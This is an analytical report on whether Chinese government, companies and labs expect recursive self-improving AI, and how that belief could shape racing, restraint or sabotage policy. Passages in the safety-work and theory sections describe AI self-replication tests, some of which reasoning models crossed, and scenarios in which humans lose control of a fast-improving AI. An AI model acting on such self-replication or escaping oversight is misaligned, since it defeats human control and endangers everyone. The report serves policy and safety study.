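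The diffusion reading therefore has better evidence about what the central government measures and demands from officials. But the government has also funded AGI research for years, so the Jamestown Foundation is right that it isn't indifferent to AGI. Yang's essay on the Five-Year Plan contains both aims. He praises China's factories, electricity and data, and expects AI to improve through use in industry. He also complains that China has mostly followed others, and that the theoretical breakthroughs behind deep learning and large models came from the West. He wants China to lead with an approach that needs less computing power.

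Arcesati adds that a pragmatic policy can rest on an extravagant belief. She calls Xi's faith that AI can fix all of China's problems no less messianic than the American hope for superintelligence, and thinks China may have an AI bubble of its own. On this view, Chinese leaders may expect nearly as much from AI as Silicon Valley does, but from millions of ordinary uses rather than a single superintelligent system. If so, their well-documented enthusiasm for AI is very weak evidence that they expect RSI.

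## What Chinese AI companies and laboratories say and do

Chinese company leaders talk about self-improving AI more openly than Chinese officials do, and the head of Alibaba has called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Several companies and laboratories are building systems that do part of AI research. Their published results so far are faster research and better small models, which fall far short of an intelligence explosion.

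### From superintelligence to "self-evolution"

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and ASI "the ultimate goal" (in the Jamestown Foundation's translation) at the company's Apsara cloud conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) describes the three stages he expected. In the first, AI learns to reason from humanity's accumulated knowledge. In the second, it learns to use tools and write programs, and Wu thought the industry was roughly at this stage. In the third, "self-iteration", it learns on its own from raw data about the physical world and surpasses people. Wu presented a similar path to ASI at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that November, as Zhang (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost.

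Wu's main example of "self-iteration" was about cars, although the term sounds like RSI. According to *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, he said that a car company now plans next year's model from second-hand information, such as customer surveys and internal discussions, and that an ASI with access to all the data could design a far better car directly. Such a system would keep getting better at designing cars, but not necessarily at designing AI. It would also have to wait for factories and drivers to produce new data, as in the slow physical loop that many Chinese scientists describe.

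Wu also has a commercial interest in what he says about superintelligence, because Alibaba rents out computing power and customers who believe him have good reason to rent more. In the same speech, he said that the world's use of tokens, the units of text that AI models process, was doubling every two to three months, according to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025).

In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She saw an "implementable and actionable path" to it, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026). Her claim is closer to RSI than Wu's, because she was talking about AI models improving themselves soon. It is also much more modest, since the industry's leading trend for a year could turn out to be just a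 useful engineering technique.

Tang Jie of Z.ai, the company known in China as Zhipu, announced the "Touch High" plan in a letter to staff on 11 July 2026. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists the plan's four priorities as long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training", and safety. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* explains "fully self-training" as AI systems creating new knowledge by playing against one another. Only this priority is clearly about self-improvement, although Mint describes the plan as two years of work on self-improving AI.

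Other companies have been less specific. DeepSeek wants to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, called AI "a long-term game" in June 2026. Zheng and Liao report in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a 'Long-Term Game'* that Tencent was answering complaints that it had been slow to develop AI. The company therefore had a reason to stress patience, so the remark is weak evidence of whether Yao expects AI to improve itself.

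### What the systems improve

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes three ways AI could improve itself recursively. It could rewrite its own code and design, produce better training data, or divide work among many specialised agents. Such self-improvement could lead to an "explosive" transition from AGI to superintelligence, particularly if AI could improve a wide range of its abilities without human help. Chinese projects use all three methods, but people still set the goals and check the results.

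| Company or group | Its term | What the AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Self-iteration | Its knowledge, from physical-world data (a forecast) |
| DeepSeek and Tsinghua | Self-principled critique tuning | The scores that guide a model's training |
| MiniMax | Self-evolution | Its own notes, skills and software tools |
| Z.ai | Fully self-training | Its training material, through self-play (a plan) |
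| Shanghai Innovation Institute | AI-for-AI research | The design, data and training of smaller models |
| ByteDance, Tsinghua and others | Genuine RSI | The methods of improvement themselves (a proposal) |

The DeepSeek method is an example of "self-improving" AI in a limited sense. In April 2025, researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua published a way to train one model using another as a judge. The judge writes its own principles and critiques, then uses them to score answers, and those scores guide further training. Digital Trends' *DeepSeek readies the next AI disruption with self-improving models* compares this to a feedback loop. The method could produce a better chatbot, but neither model invents a new way to build AI. In August 2026, DeepSeek also developed a "harness", software that lets a model carry out long tasks and run code. This would be useful to almost everyone, not only AI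 researchers.

MiniMax makes the stronger claim that M2.7, a model it released in March 2026, did 30 to 50 per cent of the work in certain research and development scenarios, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). MiniMax says that during development it let the model update its own memory and build dozens of skills for training experiments. The model's work then fed back into its own learning, which is at least one cycle of real self-improvement. But MiniMax chose the scenarios, and if it chose the most suitable ones, the model may have done only a small share of the company's total research and development work.

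The most detailed published evidence is about ASI-Evolve, a system from the Shanghai Innovation Institute that Qian counts as an attempt at RSI. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of four steps. The system first looks up relevant research and lessons from its earlier attempts. A language model then writes a new program and explains the idea behind it. Another component runs the experiment and scores the result, and an "analyzer" condenses the logs into a short report that later rounds can use.

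Xu and colleagues asked the system to improve on DeltaNet, a human design that lets language models process long texts with less computation. They gave it about 150 notes from 100 papers. After 1,773 rounds, it had found 105 designs that beat DeltaNet in models with about 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Xu and colleagues then tested five of the designs in models with 1.3 billion parameters. The five designs' average scores over 16 benchmarks ranged from 51.11 to 52.01, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, the best human design in the comparison.

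These gains are small, and the models are tiny compared with commercial ones. Gains in other areas were larger. When the system chose how to clean training data, the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 40.17 to 44.13. The system also invented new rules for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good answers. Three of these rules outperformed the standard human-designed method in a 14-billion-parameter model.

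Xu and colleagues also traced about half of the 1,773 designs to the human research in the notes and found that 10 per cent were novel. Among the 105 successful designs, only 6.6 per cent were novel. This supports the Western researchers who told interviewers that AI would be better at carrying out research than at having original ideas, though a system that mostly recombines old ideas can still make useful progress.

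Xu and colleagues overstate their work when they call it a "closed-loop" for AI self-improvement. Each round adds to ASI-Evolve's store of lessons, so its proposals get better, but the language model that writes them stays the same. To close the loop, someone would have to build one of the new designs into a much larger model and find that it did the research better. ASI-Evolve also doesn't write the low-level code that makes a design run efficiently on a chip, so a design with a good score may be too slow to use.

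Z.ai seems to be training its models for similar work. GMI Cloud's *GLM-5.3 ships as the strongest coding model among open-weight labs* describes an exercise that gives the model a simulated engineering job, with computing clusters and internal documents. The model must run experiments and make the system measurably faster. GMI Cloud is a vendor, not an independent judge, but Z.ai's own notes on the model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), report its performance on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI agent can train another model. Companies usually measure what they want to improve, so this is reasonable evidence that Z.ai wants its models to do AI research.

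The clearest Chinese account of full RSI is *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI in the paper's plan first carries out improvements that engineers have designed. It then chooses how to upgrade itself, and later decides what new information or experience it needs. In the final stage, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. Correcting one answer doesn't count as RSI, because the AI's successors have to inherit the improvement.

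The researchers believe that RSI is possible and worth pursuing, but they do not predict an intelligence explosion, and they gave no dates. They thought software engineering had a fairly clear path through the stages, while robotics and scientific discovery would be harder. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, they also acknowledged that the resources needed to develop and test each new model might outweigh the benefits. If so, self-improvement would continue for a while and then stop being worth the money.

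Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI "magically" generating better and better AIs was "nonsense", and that an AI would need to improve its hardware too. This is a strong objection to endless improvement but a weaker one to a few useful rounds, since better software can run on existing chips. One such attempt, A-Evolve-Training, modestly improved a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds.

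American companies make claims similar to MiniMax's. Anthropic says its model Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before it previewed its programming tool, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. OpenAI says it used early versions of GPT-5.3 Codex to find bugs in the model's training and evaluate test results, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. The companies differ more in what they say should happen next. Anthropic has called for the option of a temporary worldwide pause, citing the danger of losing control, while MiniMax called self-evolution "the natural next step" now that it had "fully unleashed" the productivity of its human staff.

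### Budgets

In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Wu estimated that the world had invested $400 billion in AI in the year before his speech, so Alibaba's planned annual spending was about 4 per cent of that. This is a lot of money for one company, but it doesn't necessarily reflect a plan to build superintelligence. Alibaba announced the investment seven months before Wu named superintelligence as the goal, and a growing cloud business would need new data centres anyway.

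Wu also expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, which he linked to the arrival of the "ASI era". That is growth of about 26 per cent a year, which is fast but looks more like the plan of a successful cloud company than of one that expects AI to surpass human ability in a few months.

The chip shortage also makes budgets an imperfect guide to what Chinese companies believe. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told CNA that American companies appeared several months ahead and had more computing power for deployment. He thought the shortage held Chinese researchers back, even though they were very good at getting results from scarce hardware.

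Z.ai's fundraising is more informative. In September 2026 the company said it would spend about 60 per cent of the net proceeds from a $5 billion round, or up to $3 billion, on its next models and its "fully self-training system". It did not say how much would go to self-training. Tang's promise to put AGI research ahead of short-term revenue would be stronger evidence of belief if the company gave up revenue, but it still sells programming subscriptions for $18 to $168 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

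### Safety work

The most developed Chinese plan for dealing with dangerous AI is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and if it crosses a "red line", its developer should suspend development or deployment. The framework follows Zhou Bowen's general principle, the "AI-45° Law", and makes it somewhat more concrete.

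The laboratory tested models against these lines in seven areas. Two bear directly on RSI: uncontrolled AI research, in which a system develops AI without proper human oversight, and self-replication, in which it copies itself. No model crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research. Most also stayed below the yellow line for self-replication, but some models built for step-by-step reasoning crossed it.

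These tests are good evidence that some Chinese researchers take self-improving AI seriously enough to look for it. The reassuring results are a poor guide to the present, since the models tested are now more than a year old. The framework is also voluntary, and no outside body makes a developer stop at a red line. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is helping to design both self-improving AI and the tests meant to warn of it, since some of its researchers also helped write the five-stage plan for RSI. The two roles are consistent, because the plan calls for verified testing environments that would show an update to be safe before anyone deployed it.

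The industry's joint pledge of December 2024 is less demanding. Signatories promised to test their models for serious dangers, be open about what the models can and can't do, and support research on the safety of advanced systems, but the pledge sets no threshold at which a company must stop. A company could therefore sign it out of worry about superintelligence or only to look responsible. Z.ai, which also signed the Seoul commitments, has only partly kept such promises.

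That history makes Tang's promise of "extreme safety governance" harder to judge. Mint reports that it includes billions of dollars for interpretability, the study of how AI makes decisions. This would be a sensible investment, because if AI systems begin training their successors, people will need a way to check them without relying on what the systems say about themselves. But after the 60 per cent for models and self-training, at most $2 billion of the latest round remains. Interpretability would take nearly all of that, unless Z.ai finds money elsewhere or spreads the spending over many years.

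It is also unclear what Tang wants to spend it on. TechNode and Mint translate the phrase as "safety" governance, while The Standard translates it as "security" governance, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either. The Standard describes constraints that get stronger as the model becomes more capable, which is close to Zhou's rule. Interpretability is less ambiguous because it has little to do with censoring a chatbot, although engineers also use it to fix ordinary faults.

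Z.ai has made one small sacrifice for safety. It planned to delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, the files needed to run the model, by about two weeks because the model could carry out cyberattacks. Delay is especially useful for open models because a company can't recall weights once it has published them. The concern was that people would misuse the model, not that it would escape human control.

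### Do they believe in AGI but not in superintelligence?

In his speech, Wu described AGI as a new beginning and said he expected AI to go on to surpass humans. At least as a statement of belief, this is a counterexample to the claim sometimes made that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

Chinese AI companies often use the term "AGI", but this doesn't show that they expect AI to stop at the human level, because reporters define the term differently even when writing about the same companies. Mint defines AGI as systems that think like humans, The Standard as systems that match or surpass humans, and Semafor as AI that exceeds human capabilities. By Semafor's definition, a company that wants AGI wants something close to superintelligence.

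Chinese companies talk about superintelligence but rarely about an intelligence explosion. Chow describes an American belief that the first company or country to achieve recursive self-improvement would gain an unassailable lead. The five-stage paper argues only that automating research could give developers a competitive advantage. It also predicts uneven progress, so an AI could become superhuman at programming while remaining mediocre at biology. This matters for policy because companies have less reason to fear coming second if they expect a steady advantage rather than a decisive one.

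The Jamestown Foundation interprets Wu's speech differently, as a sign that the Party-state sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary. It also cites the investment firm Shanda, which recruited a Tsinghua professor to build an AGI company, as an example of private capital following the Party's priorities. But Wu's company and Shanda both had commercial reasons for what they did. Wu also went further than the government's Five-Year Plan, which mentions AGI but does not make superintelligence a goal. His speech is better evidence that a Chinese executive can safely talk about superintelligence in public than that the government told him to.

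### Other reasons for talk and silence

Fundraising explains some of the talk about AGI. The day before Tang's letter, MiniMax's founder Yan Junjie sent one saying that his company was "all in" on AGI. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, both companies had just completed refinancing, and the first restrictions on selling their shares were ending. Early investors could now sell, which gave both founders a good reason to promise a bright future. Tang's letter was internal, but the Chinese outlet LatePost soon reported it, as the head of a listed company would expect. Still, telling shareholders that quick revenue matters less risks displeasing them, so some of Tang's enthusiasm for AGI is probably sincere.

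The Chinese companies may plausibly have imitated American laboratories too, especially MiniMax, whose announcement closely resembled OpenAI's recent one. But imitation explains less than it seems to, because the phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread widely on social media only after Anthropic's report in June 2026, nine months after Wu's remarks and three months after those of Luo and MiniMax. Tang's letter came after the report, so American influence on him is easier to suspect.

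The shortage of chips could lead companies to say either more or less about self-improvement. In January 2026 Yao named chips as one of three obstacles to China taking the lead, along with businesses' reluctance to pay for AI and a lack of researchers willing to bet on entirely new ideas, according to Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. A company with these problems may keep quiet about superintelligence because it doubts that it will be the one to build it. The five-stage paper, though, argues that RSI could reduce the labour and computing needed to develop a model, which would appeal to a company short of chips. But the experiments also use many chips, since each design that ASI-Evolve tests takes hours of training.

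Chinese investors may also prefer modest promises. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a speaker at the same January event recalled that wealthy Americans had invested in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents. He thought rich people in China would have chosen something safer, though he saw this changing. An executive who needs money from cautious investors might therefore talk about applications while privately expecting much more.

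Political caution does not seem to explain silence about RSI itself very well. Luo promoted self-evolution to a room full of policymakers, and a Tsinghua centre, TsinghuaC3I, lists recursive self-improvement first among its research directions, defining it as AI that designs and develops its own successors. Caution better explains why the companies say so little about losing control, because a company that warned of its own model escaping human control would be giving the CAC a reason not to approve it.

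## Theory: how a belief in self-improving AI could change policy

A government that comes to expect recursive self-improvement (RSI) might speed up its AI development or hold it back. It has a reason to speed up if it thinks the first country to achieve RSI will gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals, and a reason to hold back if it thinks people would lose control of the AI. A government can believe both, so knowing that it expects RSI is not enough to predict its policy.

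Both reasons depend on speed. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI improves gradually, rivals have time to see the leader's advantage coming and build their own systems or interfere. Fast RSI would take away that time, because a lead of a few months could grow to several generations of AI systems. It would also make AI harder to control, since engineers would have little time to check whether the methods that worked on one system still work on the next.

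In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that even a lead gained quickly would be decisive. The leader might need to be far ahead, and a rival's spies could steal its model before it gets that far. They add that an intelligence explosion makes humans more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

### A worked example with imaginary numbers

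Suppose two governments each choose whether to race or to restrain themselves. The numbers in this example are made up to illustrate the argument and don't come from a published model. If only one government races, it gains 100 and its rival loses 100. If both race, they are equally likely to win, so each expects 0 from the contest. If both restrain themselves, each gets 0. If either government loses control of its AI, both lose 1,000. The probability of this is q if only one government races and r if both do.

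If the rival restrains itself, racing is worth 100 − 1,000q and restraint is worth 0, so racing is the better choice only if q is below 0.10. If the rival races, racing is worth −1,000r and restraint is worth −100 − 1,000q, so racing is better only if a second racer raises the chance of disaster by less than 0.10.

| Chance of loss of control | If the rival restrains itself | If the rival races | Best choice |
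|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.02, r = 0.04 | Race: 80; restrain: 0 | Race: −40; restrain: −120 | Always race |
| q = 0.12, r = 0.15 | Race: −20; restrain: 0 | Race: −150; restrain: −220 | Copy the rival |
| q = 0.30, r = 0.50 | Race: −200; restrain: 0 | Race: −500; restrain: −400 | Always restrain |

With the lowest risks, both governments race and each ends up with −40, although each would have had 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* defines as a game where defecting is always the better choice even though both players prefer joint cooperation. With the middle risks, each government wants to hold back if it trusts the other to do so. With the highest risks, a government holds back even when its rival races, because joining in would make disaster much more likely.

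With other numbers, fear of disaster restrains only one of the two governments. If q is 0.05 and r is 0.20, each does best to do the opposite of its rival, so whichever starts first can expect the other to hold back.

All these figures assume that RSI is real. A government that gives this only a probability p should multiply every payoff by p. This leaves the best choice in each row the same but changes how much the payoffs count against the government's other aims. Suppose that in the low-risk case racing also costs 8 in money the government wants for something else. Racing beats restraint by 80p before this cost, so the government races only if p is above 0.10. Now suppose that in the high-risk case racing brings 10 in ordinary economic growth. Whatever its rival does, the government races if p is below 0.05 and restrains itself if p is above 0.10.

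Persuading both governments that RSI is real would therefore make the first start racing and the second stop. Anyone who hopes that believing in RSI will make Beijing or Washington more cautious is assuming that the government will also believe RSI is dangerous.

Expected timing has a similar effect to p. *To regulate or not* (2019) models races that will end soon separately from those that take many rounds of development. A government that is confident RSI will arrive in 30 years can still give it little weight in this year's budget.

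The two governments may also disagree about the risks. If one believes the low figures and the other the middle ones, the first will race and the second will copy it, despite thinking that a joint race has a 15 per cent chance of ending in disaster. A government that believes the high figures would restrain itself, and would expect −400 if its rival raced. It could gain far more by changing the rival's mind or stopping the rival than by anything it did with its own AI. A government's policy can therefore depend as much on what it thinks its rival believes as on its own beliefs about the risks.

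### Why racers cut corners

The chance of disaster, which the example treats as fixed, depends on how careful the racers are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a team that wins with precautions of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

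Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity (e). At 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, each chooses a precaution level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the range of possible skill. A larger μ means that skill matters more compared with taking risks.

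If μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

Knowing how skilled the teams are usually makes disaster more likely. When the two most hostile teams each learn both teams' skill levels, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. The risk rises just as much if each team learns only its own skill level, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble.

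The model is about knowing who is ahead, so it does not count against every kind of openness between the United States and China. For example, inspectors could confirm that neither country was running a forbidden project. That would tell each country whether its rival was keeping a promise, and the model does not show that this knowledge is dangerous.

The number of teams is also less clear in practice than in the model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model only two states because computing power and talent are highly concentrated. Two is the better count of competing governments, though companies within each country also compete.

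The main objection to Armstrong and colleagues' model is that it assumes some team will always build the AI, and so gives teams no option to stop racing. It also assumes that a team taking full precautions will always build the AI safely. A government that thinks nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence would reject this second assumption, and would want to stop the race rather than compete carefully.

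Roussel and colleagues make a different objection, that the model should allow disaster to be much worse than losing to a rival. This corrects less than it seems to, because enmity already measures how bad losing is relative to disaster. At an enmity of 0.1, disaster is ten times as bad as losing.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more, but it built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Participants' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices, which also depended on their opponent's behaviour, their own early habits and fear of falling behind. The risk in the experiment fell on the player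 who took it, whereas loss of control would harm everyone, so real racers may have even less reason to be careful. But volunteers playing for small stakes are very different from a government with ministries and intelligence services.

### Would rivals rather stop?

Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions behind racing and argue that those assumptions make a race self-defeating. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. A rival would then see an American project as a threat to its nuclear deterrent, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. If the rival could steal the technology, it would have less reason to attack, but the United States would lose its lead.

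Even without a war, an AI able to defeat every army would threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman have American democracy in mind, but a ruling party could fear the same from a company or one of its own factions.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, like the middle case in the worked example. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so they think inspection would not have to be perfect.

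This result depends heavily on the numbers. In the middle case of the worked example, a government needs to be at least 78 per cent confident that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the United States goes ahead, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build.

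The strongest objection is that compliance with an agreement may be hard to check. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres, which satellites and other means could detect. They concede that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make checking harder. RSI could produce such methods, since an AI that improves AI might find ways to train it with fewer chips. A government that takes software-driven RSI seriously therefore can't rely as much on counting data centres.

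Roussel and colleagues try to calculate when a government would choose to pause. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses takes no such risk but is slower. If two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas imply that each will pause if the other does, provided catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad, each will pause even if its rival races. Between those values, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

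A country that is behind has a stronger reason to race. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both countries make the same choice, and catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then does best to pause, while its rival does best to race because that is its only good chance of catching up. China could therefore fear loss of control as much as the United States does and still be less willing to stop, so different policies would not by themselves show that the two countries hold different beliefs.

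The model's assumptions favor pausing, though. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and whatever it eventually builds is certain to be safe. A government that doubts a pause would solve the control problem has less reason to pause.

Other models give compatible results. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding shared dangers, such as AI with the wrong goals, could make cooperation possible. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also includes beliefs about costs and timing and the money that AI earns along the way. Including those earnings is sensible, because a government can profit from advanced AI long before anybody wins a race.

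Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races can convince its rival that racing is necessary, and so bring about the contest it feared. This political argument may matter more than any set of payoffs. If it is right, even a false belief that a rival is racing can change policy.

### Stopping a rival by sabotage

A government that fears its rival's AI can also try to stop the rival from building it. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, others would first covertly disrupt the training of its models and, if necessary, physically damage its data centres. Every country would know this, so none would make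 the attempt.

The argument for deterrence is that a country has reason to interfere with a rival's attempt at recursive self-improvement whether or not it would succeed, because success would leave the country at the rival's mercy and a mistake could destroy everyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends this argument on the grounds that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. This is a plausible prediction about governments that believe in decisive advantage, but it doesn't follow that the result would be stable.

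*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three requirements for this kind of deterrence: clear limits that others can monitor, the ability to carry out the threat, and the will to do so. Critics doubt all three. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. This is the most serious problem, because a country that cannot tell how close its rival is to superintelligence may attack too early or too late. RSI would again make observation harder, since much of the progress could happen in software on existing machines.

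Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, are the main source of the doubts about ability and will. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of them later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat is not credible, because neither country has the means to carry it out without nuclear weapons. This objection applies more strongly to destroying data centres than to quietly corrupting a training run.

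Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments must "already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". A government that gives RSI a very low chance might build a huge data centre for ordinary business without realising that its rival sees the project as a threat to national survival. The arrangement is therefore most dangerous when only one side believes in RSI, as many people think is the case with Washington and Beijing.

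A government that believes in RSI could focus on resilience instead of racing, restraint or sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make itself more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled attacks, whatever happens on the way to AGI. A government that followed this advice could take RSI very seriously without visibly speeding up or slowing down AI development.

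### What other motives would predict

Governments have many reasons to promote or regulate AI that have nothing to do with RSI, and each should lead to somewhat different conduct.

| Explanation | What one should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that RSI brings decisive advantage | Chips and money concentrated in a few frontier projects, at the expense of current uses; secrecy; limits on researchers' movement | Chips spread widely; companies free to publish their best models |
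| Belief that RSI brings loss of control | Limits on AI research inside laboratories; costly delays; offers of mutual inspection | Rules that apply only to products the public uses |
| Catching up | Policies that follow the leader's releases; opposition to limits that would preserve the gap | Large commitments to a path the leader has not taken |
| Growth | Targets for adoption and revenue; lighter rules when the economy slows | Heavy spending on research with no foreseeable return |
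| Regime security | Strict control of public content and powerful companies; less interest in private experiments | Strict rules for systems that no member of the public can reach |
| Chip supply | Smaller models and efficient methods; a change of conduct when chips become plentiful | The same conduct before and after a large change in supply |

The clearest sign of whether a government believes people could lose control of AI is where its rules apply. Recursive self-improvement would begin inside a laboratory, before the company had a product to sell, so a government worried about it should want to know what AI systems are doing there. A government concerned with political control would care more about what a chatbot tells millions of people. Rules on AI services offered to the public could come from either concern, so they are weak evidence of which one a government has.

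The belief in decisive advantage is easier to confuse with other motives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded in 2025 that there was no real race to AGI, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models had open weights. These are useful signs, but a country that is behind could also release open weights to win users. Building domestic chip factories is even weaker evidence, since a government would want them for growth, for its armed forces or because a rival had cut off its supply.

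Chip supply limits what a government can do, whereas the other explanations concern what it wants. Just after supply changes is the best time to tell whether scarcity or a lack of interest explains its conduct. If a government suddenly had plenty of chips and used them all in factories and hospitals, it would be hard to argue that only scarcity had kept it from racing.

Timing can also help separate the effect of belief from the other explanations. If belief matters, policy should change after new evidence of AI automating AI research, even when growth, chip supply and the gap with the leader stay about the same. If catching up matters more, policy should change after a rival releases a new model, whether or not the model is relevant to RSI. But one event can fit both explanations. When an American company announces that AI is doing much of its research, Beijing learns something about both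 RSI and how far behind it is.

A lack of policy change is harder to interpret, because belief could spread among officials for years with no visible effect, and then a small further increase could reverse policy. In the high-risk case of the worked example, a government that raised its estimate of p from 0.01 to 0.04 would take RSI four times as seriously but still race for the sake of growth. A further rise to 0.11 would reverse its policy.

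## How ideas about AI risk reached Chinese policy

Warnings about losing control of AI have reached China's official texts mainly through scientists and advisers who follow the Western debate and have access to officials. The warnings have had much less effect on China's binding AI rules, which mostly concern content and consumers. None of these rules seems to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) or require laboratories to test for it.

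### From a scientist's paper to Xi's speech

According to Matt Sheehan, Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers study foreign debates about AI and bring ideas from them into the making of regulations (summarised in AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, 2026). An idea about AI risk may therefore pass through the press or a university, then an expert committee, then a regulator, before it becomes a rule, and it can stall at any stage.

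Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, Sheehan pointed to a paper and lectures by Gao Wen, the laboratory head who once briefed Xi Jinping, as an early sign that influential Chinese scientists were thinking about AI catastrophe. The leadership's formula, "safe, reliable and controllable", seemed at the time to be about national security and China's sovereignty over the technology. Sheehan found the first hint of the scientists' concerns in policy in a set of ethical norms published in September 2021 by an expert committee advising the science ministry. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired the committee and that the norms already included the demand that AI stay "always under human control". The government repeated the phrase in a diplomatic text two years later, and Xi used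 it in July 2026.

This sequence suggests, but doesn't prove, that Party leaders took the wording from the advisers. The Party wants control of most things, so its leaders could have come up with the phrase themselves.

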